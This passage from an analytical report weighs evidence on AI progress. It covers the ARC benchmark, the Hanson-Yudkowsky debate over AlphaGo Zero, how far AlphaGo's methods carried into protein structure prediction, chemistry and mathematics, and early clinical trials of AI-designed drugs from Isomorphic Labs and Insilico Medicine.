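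To measure learning more directly, Chollet designed the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle gives a few examples of one grid of coloured squares turning into another. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The puzzles assume only basic knowledge that Chollet thinks people are born with, such as what an object is and how to compare small numbers. The best models did poorly on ARC for several years, but *PotARCin* (2026) reports that reasoning models now come close to the top score on the original version. ARC's organisers have released harder versions.

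Either these models have acquired some of the ability that Chollet wanted to measure, or developers have found a way to raise ARC scores without it, perhaps by training on many similar puzzles. *PotARCin* investigates this by testing whether a model that has inferred a rule can reuse it on closely related problems. The high scores do not contradict Chollet, who had allowed that methods derived from deep learning might one day generalise more strongly. They are harder to reconcile with the claim in Brooks's *Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* that language models "cannot reason at all". Brooks means that the models are not doing what people do when they reason. That may be true, but it is no longer useful for predicting which reasoning problems they will fail to solve.

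### The dispute over AlphaGo Zero

The best-known argument for inferring general ability from one skill came out of an older debate between Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and the economist Robin Hanson. MIRI collected it as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013). "Foom" was their word for a single AI system improving so fast that it overtakes the rest of the world. Hanson thought this unlikely because he expected broad ability to need a lot of accumulated knowledge and many specialised parts, built and shared by many companies. Yudkowsky thought a better basic design could matter more.

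In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), Yudkowsky argued that DeepMind's result favoured his side of the debate with Hanson. He reasoned that if Hanson were right, a program built without human knowledge of a subject should do badly at it, and no single laboratory should get far ahead. AlphaGo Zero was built without centuries of human Go theory, yet it was stronger than its predecessor and had a simpler design, and DeepMind was far ahead of everyone else. In about two years, Go programs had gone from never nearly beating a professional to playing far better than any of them. Yudkowsky concluded that simple methods can produce large, sudden gains even without an AI that improves itself.

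He conceded that AlphaGo Zero was not a general AI and that Go is a closed system suited to self-play. But people had studied the same closed system for centuries, and the program overtook them in three days. He also admitted that he had not predicted AlphaGo and had lost money betting against the speed of its progress.

Hanson replied that AlphaGo Zero was one more simple, general tool. Computers already had superhuman ways to sort lists and make predictions by linear regression, and these had not brought human-level AI close. Most software solves problems by combining simple tools in complicated ways, and Hanson expected broad ability to require such combinations too. He argued that the best evidence would come from systems that had broad ability, such as the human brain, and that one narrow program relying mainly on one tool provided little evidence either way.

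He also argued from economics that a human-level AI would need a range of abilities more like a whole nation's than a single firm's. One clever idea can transform a firm's product, but nations advance through many small improvements. He therefore considered a sudden jump in Go compatible with slow progress overall.

In the discussion that followed, one reader objected that the result must be at least weak evidence for Yudkowsky. Hanson compared the result to a large terrorist attack, which is some evidence that attacks are becoming more frequent. But every quiet day before the attack was slight evidence of the opposite, so the whole record may leave the estimate unchanged. Another participant suggested that a better test would be whether AI systems kept gaining ability for years without becoming more complex, which would favour Yudkowsky.

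A critic in an online discussion, *[Link] AlphaGo*, had raised a similar objection to Yudkowsky's enthusiasm for the original AlphaGo, writing that his argument "proves too much". When programs mastered checkers and chess, people could equally have said that searching through possibilities was the foundation of intelligence and that only engineering remained.

### General methods and general systems

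Yudkowsky and Hanson were partly talking about different kinds of generality, which Brundage had distinguished in 2016. A method is general if developers can use it to build systems for many tasks, as DeepMind did with AlphaZero, while a system is general if it can handle many tasks itself. Brundage argued that progress on general methods for building narrow systems need not mean much progress on building general systems. In his view, general systems would need transfer learning, which means using what they learned on one task to do another, and had not yet had their "Atari/AlphaGo moment".

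That moment probably came with GPT-3 in 2020. Language models like GPT-3 learn by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a vast collection of text. The text covers so many subjects that a single network has to pick up many skills to predict it well. A user can then describe a new task in words, or give a few examples, without retraining the model. Daniel Kokotajlo commented some years later that much of Yudkowsky's essay applied to GPT-2 and GPT-3, because a simple, standard design with a lot of computing power had beaten more specialised algorithms.

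Brundage's distinction has held up well. Developers built general systems by training them to predict human writing, not by extending self-play and tree search from one game to the next. They later improved these systems with reinforcement learning, which the game-playing systems had also used.

Yudkowsky was right that a simple design could achieve a lot, and he later wrote that even he had been surprised by how little complexity these systems needed. His point about human knowledge did not carry over to language models, which depend on an enormous store of human writing, the kind of resource AlphaGo Zero did without. DeepMind's lead in Go did not last either, since outsiders had built their own superhuman programs by 2019. Several companies now offer general-purpose models of similar strength, and no single system has overtaken the rest of the world.

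Hanson's record is just as mixed. He was right that AlphaGo Zero revealed little about how to build a system with broad ability. But the core of such a system turned out to be much simpler than he expected, although companies surround it with search tools and other software. His estimate that human-level AI might take centuries at past rates of progress now looks far too long. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he said that big, sudden innovations that greatly improved a system's performance could change his view of intelligence. The transformer, the 2017 network design behind GPT-3 and its successors, is arguably such an innovation.

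### Current abilities as a guide to future ones

Sceptics often support their case by listing what current systems cannot do. Erdil (2025) argues in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, an essay for the research group Epoch AI, that such lists are a poor basis for forecasts more than a few years ahead. Extrapolation works fairly well for tasks that AI can already do at some minimal level, but it fails for those AI cannot yet do at all, because people assume that future systems will be better versions of present ones.

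Erdil gives several examples. In a 2013 paper on which jobs computers might take over, Frey and Osborne wrote that what computers can do depends on a programmer's ability to write rules for every contingency. Deep learning then produced systems whose internal workings no programmer had specified. Later in the decade, the book *Prediction Machines* described AI as a source of cheap predictions, and models that generate text and images followed. The book was closer to right than Erdil allows, since language models work by prediction, but it understated how much prediction could do. Andrew Ng's 2016 table of what AI could do included neither programming nor mathematics.

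Mitchell had criticised the same article by Ng for the opposite mistake. Ng had written that AI could probably soon automate any mental task that takes a person less than a second, and Mitchell thought this vastly underestimated how much unconscious work goes into perception. Both criticisms are fair, because Ng's rule was too optimistic about seeing and moving, and his table did not indicate what language models would do.

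The forecast in Erdil's last example still has years to run, so it has not yet failed. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by about 0.7% over ten years. In Erdil's rough reconstruction of the reasoning, language models could affect 20% of tasks, and automation would pay for itself in 23% of those, which leaves 4.6% of the economy. A cost saving of about 15% on that share raises output by about 0.8%. Erdil accepts this as an estimate for better versions of the language models of the time, but expects AI to take on many new tasks within the decade. Erdil also chose examples of failed extrapolations without counting successful ones, so the examples show that the method can fail but not how often.

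For tasks that AI cannot yet do, Erdil starts from the human brain, which performs perhaps 10^15 operations a second. A person lives about 10^9 seconds by the age of 30, so 10^24 operations should be enough to train a system with human abilities. Developers passed that figure around 2023, which suggests that they still lack a good enough learning algorithm. Erdil assumes that finding one will take a total of between 10^30 operations, the upper end of his range for what people have already used, and 10^45, a limit on what evolution could have used. He treats the algorithm as equally likely to be found at each tenfold step in between. Computing should grow about a thousandfold by 2030, which covers three of the fifteen steps and gives a 20% chance of finding it by then. Erdil halves this for uncertainty about the model, then says the true figure should be significantly higher than 10%, because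 developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more computing.

The arithmetic is simple, but the answer depends heavily on treating the steps as equally likely, and nobody has good evidence that they are. Mitchell rejects the comparison with the brain's computing power altogether, arguing that human intelligence also depends on having a body and emotions.

Despite their disagreement, Mitchell and Erdil both expected perception and movement to be harder for machines than many tasks that people find difficult, because evolution has had far longer to refine seeing and moving than abstract reasoning. That prediction has held up better than any other in this dispute. By 2026 language models were scoring close to the maximum on the original ARC, while Brooks was still waiting for a laboratory robot that could find its way around an ordinary home.

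## What passed from Go to protein structure, chemistry and mathematics

In 2016 DeepMind hoped that AlphaGo's methods would work on scientific problems. Researchers have since published the designs of many scientific systems, so anyone can check them for the parts used in AlphaGo: deep neural networks, data from people, self-play, tree search and automatic scoring. AlphaFold, the most famous of these systems, has much less in common with AlphaGo than its name suggests. A lesser-known program that university researchers wrote to plan chemical syntheses is much closer to AlphaGo's design.

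### How the first AlphaFold worked

A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds. Their order, called the sequence, largely determines the shape the chain folds into. Biologists can read the sequence cheaply from DNA, but measuring a single shape can take months or years. AlphaFold predicts the shape from the sequence.

Both versions get most of their clues from evolution. Related proteins in different species tend to have similar shapes but slightly different sequences. In what biologists call co-evolution, a mutation in one amino acid often goes with a compensating mutation in another that touches it in the folded protein, even when the two are far apart along the chain.

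The version that DeepMind entered in the 2018 prediction contest worked in four steps:

1. It searched databases for related sequences and lined them up with the input.
2. A neural network used the lined-up sequences to estimate the distance between every pair of amino acids, giving a probability to each range of distances.
3. The program turned these probabilities into a score for any possible shape. Shapes that fitted the network's estimates scored lower, and overlapping atoms added a penalty.
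4. It adjusted the angles along the chain, little by little, in whichever direction lowered the score, and stopped when the score no longer improved. This procedure is gradient descent.

AlphaFold's network learned from 29,427 proteins whose shapes laboratories had already measured (*Deep Learning-Based Advances in Protein Structure Prediction*), not by playing against itself. The team also tried more elaborate ways of searching for the right shape, such as assembling it from fragments, but *Protein structure prediction using multiple deep neural networks* (Senior, Evans and colleagues) reports that simple gradient descent did just as well as searches that needed more computation. The biologist Mohammed AlQuraishi, who competed against DeepMind that year, wrote in *AlphaFold @ CASP13* (2018) that the team discovered this halfway through the contest and switched to gradient descent.

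The contest, CASP, takes place every two years. The organisers release the sequences of proteins whose shapes are not yet public, and competitors typically have three weeks to submit predictions. The main score, GDT_TS, is the average of the percentages of the chain's central carbon atoms that lie within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions (*Implications of AlphaFold2 for crystallographic phasing by molecular replacement*). A carbon atom is about 1.4 ångströms wide. If the four percentages were 40, 70, 90 and 100, the score would be 75.

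In 2018 AlphaFold averaged a score of 61.4 on the hardest proteins, those with no close relative of known shape to copy, and scored 70 or more on 11 of 43. It won clearly, but a score around 60 usually means that the overall shape is roughly right and many of the details are wrong.

### What AlphaFold 2 changed

DeepMind spent about six months trying to improve this design, decided it would never be accurate enough to be useful to biologists, and started again. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes the result as a completely different model.

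AlphaFold 2 still begins with the sequence and its relatives, and it can also use the known shapes of similar proteins. Its network keeps two tables. One has a row for each related sequence and a column for each position in the chain. The other has an entry for every pair of positions and stores the network's estimate of their spatial relationship. Each of the network's 48 blocks passes information between the tables, so evolutionary evidence can change an estimate about the shape, and the new estimate can change how the network interprets the sequences. The network also updates pairs of positions in groups of three, because if A is close to B and B is close to C, then A cannot be far from C.

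A second part of the network converts the tables into a structure. It treats each amino acid as a separate piece, starts with all of them at the same point, and moves and rotates them into place. AlphaFold 2 then feeds the result back through the whole network several times. It also estimates how reliable each part of its prediction is.

The team trained the network on sequences from the Protein Data Bank, a public collection of measured structures, to reduce the distance between the predicted and measured positions of atoms. They also hid parts of the related sequences and trained the network to fill them in, a technique borrowed from language models.

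One further training step slightly resembles self-play. The team used a trained network to predict the shapes of about 350,000 proteins, kept the predictions with the highest confidence scores, and trained a new network on a mixture of these and measured structures. Even a weak Go player's games give reliable information about what works, because each game ends with a definite winner, whereas the team had only the network's own confidence scores to separate good predictions from bad ones. The extra step improved accuracy considerably, but Jumper and colleagues report that the network could reach high accuracy without it.

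AlphaFold 2 repeatedly revises one working structure and does not use tree search either. AlphaGo, by contrast, followed and compared thousands of alternative continuations. In his conversation with Manyika, Hassabis stresses that both networks learned which small fraction of the possibilities was worth considering. A typical protein could take about 10^300 shapes, far more than there are positions in Go. This similarity explains why neural networks helped with both problems, but many systems developed without any influence from AlphaGo would share it.

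| | AlphaFold 1 (CASP13, 2018) | AlphaFold 2 (CASP14, 2020) |
|---|---|---|
| GDT_TS | Average of 61.4 on the hardest targets | Median of 92.4 on all targets |
| Median error along the backbone | 6.6 Å | 0.96 Å |
| Targets on which it was the best entrant | 25 of 43 | 88 of 97 |

The two GDT_TS figures are not quite comparable, because the second includes easier proteins. In the hardest category, DeepMind reported a median of 87 for AlphaFold 2, which is still a large improvement. The next best group in 2020 had a median backbone error of 2.8 Å. *The breakthrough in protein structure prediction* reports that the runners-up usually scored below 60 on the hardest targets, about the same as the first AlphaFold two years earlier.

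### What the protein project took from the Go project

Some of the people behind AlphaFold 2 had worked on AlphaGo, even if the algorithm did not come from Go. Hassabis, Silver and Koray Kavukcuoglu co-wrote both the 2016 AlphaGo paper and the AlphaFold 2 paper, but the second has 34 authors, so most of the team came from elsewhere.

The most important newcomer was John Jumper, who led AlphaFold 2. He had spent three years simulating proteins at D. E. Shaw Research, then written a doctoral thesis in Chicago on machine-learning methods that needed less computation for the same problem. *Starting at Go* (Rothman, 2023) reports that Jumper heard rumours that DeepMind was moving into protein folding after Go and got his CV to Hassabis, who later called him "critical to the problem being solved". The win at Go therefore helped indirectly, by leading to the project that attracted Jumper.

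Computing power probably mattered less than people often assume. The main training run for AlphaFold 2 took about 11 days on 128 TPU cores, while DeepMind used 5,000 TPUs to generate AlphaZero's practice games. But one successful run is only part of the computing a project needs. AlQuraishi thought DeepMind found its simple ideas in 2018 because it had the staff and machines to try many complicated ones quickly.

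He put even more weight on how DeepMind organised the work. In *AlphaFold2 @ CASP14* (AlQuraishi, 2020), he pointed out that its researchers were experienced professionals with few administrative duties, all working towards one result. The team listed 18 joint first authors on its contest abstract, which would be very unusual at a university, where students and junior researchers need individual credit and leave after a few years. Academic groups also tended to keep their methods secret until each contest was over, so ideas spread between them only once every two years.

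It is harder to trace how much confidence the team drew from the Go project. For six months to a year after the restart, which Hassabis has described as a scary period, the new system was less accurate than the old one. A team with less backing might well have gone back to the earlier design. The win in Seoul probably made it easier to keep going. Still, Rothman attributes the team's persistence to the conviction Hassabis shared with Jumper, who had played no part in AlphaGo.

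### Whether the breakthrough needed AlphaGo

Protein prediction was already improving when DeepMind arrived. After about ten years with almost no progress, several academic groups learned to extract co-evolution from large sets of sequences, and the results began to show in the contests of 2014 and 2016. In 2016 Jinbo Xu's group showed that a deep network could make much better use of this information. These early methods predicted only whether two amino acids were in contact. The obvious next step was to predict the distance between them. *Toward the solution of the protein structure prediction problem* recounts that three entrants did this in 2018, namely AlphaFold, Xu's RaptorX-Contact and DMPfold. Xu had posted the idea publicly a few weeks before the results came out.

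AlQuraishi estimated that AlphaFold 1 made nearly two contests' worth of progress in one. The runner-up, Yang Zhang's group, still used contacts but had much better software for folding the chain. Xu's distances combined with Zhang's software might have matched AlphaFold, and AlQuraishi thought the field could have done this by 2020. On that estimate, DeepMind's 2018 result came about two years early.

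AlphaFold 2 was much further ahead of other groups than the first AlphaFold had been. After the 2018 contest, AlQuraishi had expected typical errors of about 4 Å by 2022, and scores above 90 for most proteins only in the late 2020s. The other groups' results in 2020 roughly matched his forecast for errors. Those results may still overstate the progress the field would have made without DeepMind, because the runner-up that year, David Baker's group in Seattle, had already built a system very similar to the first AlphaFold.

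At the 2020 conference, DeepMind gave only an outline of its new method. Baker's group combined that outline with its own ideas to build RoseTTAFold, which came close to AlphaFold 2's accuracy, and published it in July 2021, within days of DeepMind's paper. A university laboratory was evidently able to build such a system in about seven months once it knew roughly what to do and that it would work. This doesn't show how long the laboratory would have needed to find the ideas by itself.

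Most of those ideas came from outside Go. Attention, the mechanism that determines which pieces of information a network combines, came from language processing. AlQuraishi and another group had separately built the first networks that predicted structure directly from sequence, though neither was very accurate. Decades of laboratory work produced the measured structures, and cheaper DNA sequencing made the related sequences available.

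The breakthrough would probably still have come without AlphaGo, and probably even without DeepMind, but later. Hassabis had wanted to work on protein folding since the 1990s, so a defeat in Seoul might only have postponed the project. Without DeepMind, the breakthrough would likely have taken several more years. AlQuraishi's dates suggest a delay of up to about eight years, but he was expecting slow progress just before the field's fastest advance, so his forecast is weak evidence of what other groups would have done.

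### Planning how to make a molecule

Chemists and computer scientists at the University of Münster and Shanghai University produced the clearest early case of AlphaGo's method working in science. They applied it to retrosynthesis, the backwards planning that chemists usually use to make a new molecule, such as a possible drug. Chemists ask which simpler molecules could react to produce the one they want, then how to make those, until they reach chemicals they can buy. This closely resembles a puzzle game in which the position is the set of molecules still to be made, a move is a chemical reaction in reverse, and the player wins when only available chemicals are left.

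In *Towards "AlphaChem"* (2017), Marwin Segler, Mike Preuss and Mark Waller set out to apply lessons from computer Go to chemistry, about a year after DeepMind published AlphaGo's design. A fuller version, *Learning to Plan Chemical Syntheses* (Segler, Preuss and Waller, 2017), appeared in Nature in 2018.

Their program extracts rules from 12.4 million published reactions, some dating back to 1771. It then uses three neural networks inside a tree search:

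- The first picks up to 50 promising reactions from about 300,000 rules, much as AlphaGo's policy network picked plausible moves.
- The second removes reactions that probably would not work on the molecule in question.
- The third chooses from only about 17,000 rules but is nine times faster than the first, and quickly plays the puzzle to the end to estimate whether a position is promising.

Segler and colleagues used almost the same formula as AlphaGo to choose which branch to explore, but they also needed a second network to judge whether a reaction would work. Go needs no such network because its rules settle whether a move is legal. In chemistry, only an experiment or a very slow calculation can settle whether a reaction works, which the team says is why it could not use self-play. Chemists rarely publish their failures, so to train the second network the team had to generate 100 million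 reactions that it assumed would fail.

The researchers tested the program on 497 molecules that chemists had first reported after the period covered by the training data. With one minute per molecule, the program found routes for 92%, compared with 71% for a simpler search guided by the same kind of network and 4% for the traditional method, which used a hand-written scoring formula. With much more time, the gap between the two network-guided searches narrowed, and they found routes for 95% and 84%. The neural network therefore accounted for most of the improvement, while tree search added speed and a smaller gain in the number of molecules solved.

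"Solved" here means that the route ends in available chemicals and every step follows an extracted rule, not that anyone has made the molecule that way. To check whether the routes were sensible, the team showed 45 chemists pairs of routes to the same molecule without revealing where they came from. The chemists chose the program's route over the published one 57% of the time, which was not statistically significant. They clearly preferred the program's routes to those from the traditional method. The program could not handle natural products, the often complicated molecules that living things make, and it had trouble predicting the three-dimensional arrangement of atoms.

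Later work makes AlphaGo's kind of search look less important. Chen and colleagues (2020), in *Retro*, introduced a different neural-guided search, based on a classic method for finding short paths. In *Mind the Retrosynthesis Gap* (2022), Chen's search solved more molecules than AlphaGo-style search with nearly every network tested. *Re-evaluating Retrosynthesis Algorithms with Syntheseus* (2023) found little difference between the two. The choice of network mattered far more. In the 2022 comparison, changing the network but not the search method raised the share of molecules solved from 51% to 81%.

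### Matrix multiplication and formal proofs

DeepMind's closest successors to AlphaGo are in mathematics, where a computer can check an answer exactly. AlphaTensor, from October 2022, looks for faster ways to multiply matrices, the grids of numbers that neural networks multiply constantly. The schoolbook method for two-by-two matrices needs eight multiplications. In 1969 Volker Strassen found a method that needs seven, and applying it twice to four-by-four matrices takes 49.

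AlphaTensor treats the search for a better method as a single-player game. The board is a three-dimensional block of numbers that represents the problem. Each move subtracts a simple pattern from the block and corresponds to one multiplication. When every number reaches zero, the moves give a method that is certain to be correct, and fewer moves mean a faster method. AlphaTensor chooses moves with a network and a tree search adapted from AlphaZero. It learns from its own games, though this is not self-play in the strict sense because there is no opponent. It also trains on artificial examples, made by choosing random moves and adding up their patterns to get a starting position with a known solution.

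AlphaTensor found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices with 47 multiplications, although the method works only in an arithmetic with two numbers, 0 and 1. For five-by-five matrices in the same arithmetic, it reduced the record from 98 multiplications to 96. Within days, the mathematicians Manuel Kauers and Jakob Moosbauer started from AlphaTensor's answer and reduced the count to 95 without using a neural network.

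AlphaProof applies a similar approach to formal proofs in Lean. A position is what remains to be proved, and a move is a line of Lean. A language model suggests lines, and a tree search explores where they lead. Unlike a move in Go, a step can split a problem into several parts, and the program must prove them all to complete the proof. When AlphaProof finds a proof, Lean confirms it, and training makes the steps in that proof more likely in future.

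Go programs can generate unlimited practice by playing against themselves, but a theorem prover needs problems to work on. To train AlphaProof, DeepMind used a language model to translate about a million human-written problems into Lean, often in several versions, which produced tens of millions of formal statements. Mistranslated statements were still useful for practice because AlphaProof could try to prove or disprove them as written. For very hard problems, AlphaProof also generated variations and trained on those before returning to the original.

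At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and a separate geometry system solved a fourth. Together they earned a silver-medal score. People had translated the problems into Lean, and some solutions took up to three days, while human contestants get two sessions of four and a half hours. Hassabis is right to call AlphaProof the most direct descendant of AlphaGo's architecture. But AlphaProof also needed a language model trained on human mathematics and code, and AlphaGo could not have supplied that model.

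### AlphaEvolve and language models that reason

In his anniversary essay, Hassabis also compares AlphaEvolve, a DeepMind system that improves computer programs, to AlphaGo searching for the best move. AlphaEvolve starts with a working program and has language models propose changes to it. A scoring program tests each new version, and the best versions become the starting points for more changes. Computer scientists had been improving programs by this kind of simulated evolution for decades before AlphaGo.

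In 2025 AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply four-by-four matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, a setting in which AlphaTensor had not improved on Strassen's 49. Mathematicians and DeepMind have now made progress on matrix multiplication with three different kinds of search, all of which relied on exact automatic scoring. That scoring is possible because of the nature of the problem and did not come from AlphaGo.

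The comparison is looser still for DeepMind's AI co-scientist, in which language-model agents debate scientific hypotheses. Hassabis says it uses search and reasoning principles from AlphaGo, and that it independently reached the same hypothesis about antimicrobial resistance as a team at Imperial College London. But no program could score that hypothesis as right or wrong, and the Imperial researchers had spent years testing it in the laboratory.

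The case for a link to AlphaGo is stronger for reasoning models, which are language models trained to work through a problem at length before answering. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described how it trained one of them, R1-Zero. The model writes several solutions to each problem, a program checks the answers, and the training makes the more successful solutions more likely. This raised its score on a difficult American mathematics contest from 15.6% to 71.0%. AlphaGo's developers had done something similar in 2016 when they made the winner's moves more likely after each practice game. But researchers had been training neural networks by trial and error since at least the early 1990s, when an IBM program learned to play backgammon well by playing against itself. AlphaGo made the technique famous and helped to show how much it could achieve.

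DeepSeek also tried tree search, inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero, but could not get it to work well in training, so R1-Zero learns by trial and error without it. A piece of text can continue in far more ways than a game of Go, and the company found it hard to train a network to judge whether a half-finished argument was going well.

Google has published less about its own models. Hassabis writes that an advanced version of Gemini reached gold-medal standard at the 2025 Olympiad with "an approach inspired by AlphaGo", but does not explain the approach. He told Manyika that the model translated problems into formal mathematics before solving them, but DeepMind announced in July 2025 that the model had worked in ordinary language throughout. If the announcement is right, the model had no proof checker during the contest and was less like AlphaGo than AlphaProof was.

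### Method, organisation and belief

| System | Deep networks | Self-play | Tree search | Automatic scoring | Human data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (2016) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Games between strong players |
| Synthesis planner (2017) | Yes | No | Yes | Partial: checks that a route is complete, not that it works | Published reactions |
| AlphaFold 1 (2018) | Yes | No | No | Only for measured proteins | Measured structures |
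| AlphaFold 2 (2020) | Yes | No | No | Only for measured proteins | Measured structures |
| AlphaTensor (2022) | Yes | No opponent, but learns from its own games | Yes | Yes | None needed for training |
| AlphaProof (2024) | Yes | No opponent, but learns from its own proofs | Yes | Yes | Mathematical text, code and problems |
| AlphaEvolve (2025) | Yes | No | No, uses simulated evolution | Yes | Text and code behind its language models |
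| DeepSeek's R1-Zero (2025) | Yes | No opponent, but learns from its own answers | No | Yes, in training | Text behind its language model |

Every system in the table uses deep networks, but these had already transformed image recognition by 2012, so their later success is only weak evidence about AlphaGo in particular. The combination of a network with tree search is more distinctive, and it has worked in chemistry, matrix multiplication and formal proof. This is good evidence that the method carries over to problems with separate steps and a recognisable end. Learning from the system's own attempts carried over only where a computer could also check the result reliably.

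Protein structure did not fit this pattern. Someone who predicted in 2016 that AlphaGo's method would spread to fields where a computer could check the answers would have expected it to succeed most in mathematics, and would have had no particular reason to choose proteins. Hassabis chose proteins and was right, but the systems that succeeded used neither self-play nor tree search. AlphaGo's win in Seoul was therefore a better guide to what DeepMind would achieve than to the methods it would use.

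AlphaFold's success is therefore evidence of DeepMind's strength as an organisation. DeepMind could hire specialists, keep them on one problem for years and pay for a restart, but it also entered a field that richer companies had neglected. AlQuraishi harshly criticised the drug industry for spending almost nothing on predicting protein structures, though it had far more to gain from them than Google did. A forecaster who credits AlphaFold's success entirely to DeepMind's ability will probably expect too much of the company in fields where strong competitors are already trying hard.

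Confidence in the approach also spread, and chemistry gives the clearest example. Segler and colleagues had no connection with DeepMind, but they cite AlphaGo as their inspiration and had a working program within about a year. At DeepMind, the match seems to have determined when the protein project began. But people with this confidence also take on problems that turn out to be unsuitable, and researchers rarely write up projects that they started because of AlphaGo and then abandoned.

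## What clinical trials show about AI-designed drugs

AlphaFold 2 helps with a problem near the start of drug development, but most of the time and many of the failures come later. Researchers usually begin with a target, which is something in the body, most often a protein, that they think plays a part in a disease. Chemists then look for a molecule that attaches to the target and changes how it behaves. They make and test variants until they have one worth developing, called the preclinical candidate. After safety tests in animals, the company can ask for permission to test it in people.

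Trials in people have three phases. If a drug passes all three, the company applies to a regulator such as the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) for approval. The trial figures below are from the FDA, as listed in AIAIAI.FYI's *AI drug pipeline tracker*. The estimate for the earlier stages is from *AI in Drug Discovery*, a 2026 review of the field's failures.

| Stage | Typical length | Share that move on | Help from a predicted protein structure |
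|---|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | 3 to 6 years, together with the next two stages | – | Little |
| Designing a molecule | (as above) | – | A lot |
| Tests in cells and animals | (as above) | – | Some, if it warns that the molecule may also attach to other proteins |
| Phase 1: safety and dose, in 20 to 100 people | Several months | 70% | Only through a better molecule |
| Phase 2: first signs of benefit, in up to several hundred patients | Several months to 2 years | 33% | Only through a better molecule |
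| Phase 3: benefit compared with the alternative, in 300 to 3,000 patients | 1 to 4 years | 25–30% | Only through a better molecule |
| Review by the regulator | About 6 months for a priority application | – | None |

Chemists can use a predicted structure to find a pocket in the protein where a drug might fit, then concentrate on molecules of roughly the right shape. They cannot determine from the structure alone how tightly a molecule will bind, how quickly the liver will break it down, or whether blocking the protein will make a patient better. Companies usually begin to find out whether patients benefit in phase 2 trials.

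The lengths in the table leave out the time between trials, which can be long. For cancer drugs, *Big Data and Artificial Intelligence in Cancer Drug Discovery* gives an average of 10.8 years for the three phases and a less than 5% chance of passing all of them.

### Isomorphic Labs and its first trial

Isomorphic Labs, which Hassabis founded in 2021, is the most direct test of whether AlphaFold leads to medicines. In 2024 the company and Google DeepMind released AlphaFold 3, which predicts how proteins fit together with other molecules, including drugs. Isomorphic signed research deals with Novartis and Eli Lilly the same year.

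Isomorphic Labs originally aimed to have its first drugs in trials by the end of 2025. In July of that year its president, Colin Murdoch, told Fortune that the company was hiring for trials and "getting very close", but admitted that it had not yet tested a drug of its own in people (Nolan, 2025, *Alphabet’s Isomorphic Labs has grand ambitions to ‘solve all diseases’ with AI*). The company did not start a trial that year. Its goal is now the end of 2026, according to AiSeek's *Isomorphic Labs partners with MSD to apply AI-driven drug design to oncology* (2026).

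In February 2026 Isomorphic Labs announced a set of models it calls its drug design engine. The company said it had needed more than AlphaFold 3 because understanding structures alone "was not sufficient" for designing drugs on a computer. AlphaFold 3 was also less accurate on proteins and molecules unlike those in its training data, and some of the best opportunities for new drugs involve such proteins and molecules.

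The new engine more than doubled AlphaFold 3's accuracy on such cases, in the hardest category of a benchmark built from unfamiliar pairs of proteins and small molecules. It was 2.3 times as likely to make a high-quality prediction of how an antibody attaches to its target. Isomorphic also reports that the engine estimates how tightly small molecules bind more accurately than the best physics-based methods, and at far lower cost. A computer can score all these predictions against laboratory measurements, but it cannot score a prediction that a new drug will help patients.

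Isomorphic Labs had still not started a trial when it announced its $5 billion funding round on 17 November. Jensen (2026) reports in *AI drugmaker Isomorphic restocks with $5B fundraise* that this round and the company's $2.1 billion round in May were the two largest in biotech that year. On 19 November, Isomorphic Labs announced a research collaboration with the drug company MSD to find new cancer drug candidates. By early December, it had apparently not announced a first trial patient, and less than four weeks remained to meet the revised goal.

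Isomorphic has not started a trial, so slow trials and cautious regulators can't explain this delay. The company has spent all of its five years on the stages that AI is supposed to speed up. Five years is within the usual range of three to six, and it spent part of that time building its models. It may also have picked difficult targets. But the missed date is a reason for caution about forecasts based on AlphaFold, because the people who knew the technology best were wrong about a step they expected to take within months.

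### Rentosertib

Insilico Medicine, an AI drug company, got to human trials much faster with rentosertib, a drug for idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis. The disease scars the lungs and typically kills within two to four years of diagnosis. Existing drugs slow the scarring but do not reverse it.

Rentosertib has a strong claim to be AI-discovered because Insilico used AI to choose both the target and the molecule. One program combined data from scarred tissue with scientific papers, patents and maps of how proteins interact, then ranked possible targets. The top-ranked target in its class was TNIK, an enzyme that drug companies had largely ignored in this disease. A second program generated molecules to block TNIK, and chemists made, tested and improved them. *A small-molecule TNIK inhibitor targets fibrosis in preclinical and clinical models* reports that getting from target to preclinical candidate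 took roughly 18 months. In a phase 1 trial in 78 healthy people, the drug was safe enough for testing to continue.

According to Insilico Medicine (2026), the phase 2a trial, a small, early kind of phase 2, randomly assigned 71 patients at 22 sites in China to a placebo or one of three dosing schedules for 12 weeks. Neither the patients nor their doctors knew who was getting which. The trial's main aim was to check safety, but the researchers also measured forced vital capacity, the amount of air a person can blow out after a full breath. It rose by an average of 98.4 mL in patients taking 60 mg once a day, the top dose, and fell by 20.3 mL in those on placebo.

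The 118.7 mL difference between the top dose and placebo would be impressive if it held up, since *TechBio 3.0 closes the drug discovery loop* puts the smallest change that matters to patients at about 80 mL. But only 18 patients took the top dose and 17 took the placebo. AJMC's *AI-Derived Therapy for IPF Shows Potential in Phase 2a Trial* (2025) gives 95% confidence intervals of 10.9 to 185.9 mL for the top dose and −116.1 to 75.6 mL for placebo. Those intervals imply standard errors of about 45 and 49 mL, which combine to about 66 mL for the difference between the groups, or a 95% margin of error of about 130 mL. On this rough calculation, the margin is slightly larger than the difference, so chance alone could explain the whole effect.

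The safety figures are hard to interpret for the same reason. Seven of the 18 patients on the top dose had a serious adverse event, compared with three of the 17 on placebo. These counts include all serious events during treatment, whatever the cause. PUMCH, the hospital that led the trial, nevertheless reported no serious safety issues in *New Hope for Idiopathic Pulmonary Fibrosis* (2025) and said that all the side effects went away when patients stopped taking the drug.

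Companies often run a larger phase 2b trial at this point, but Insilico decided to go straight to phase 3 in China, as Citeline's *Insilico Fast-Tracks First AI-Designed TNIK Inhibitor For IPF* reports. That saves time, but it means phase 3 starts with less evidence that the drug helps at all. Insilico announced the first phase 3 patient on 9 September 2026. The trial is due to enrol 320 patients at 47 centres and compare the drug with placebo for a year. Its main measure, according to Respiratory Therapy, is how fast patients lose lung capacity. Results are about three years away.

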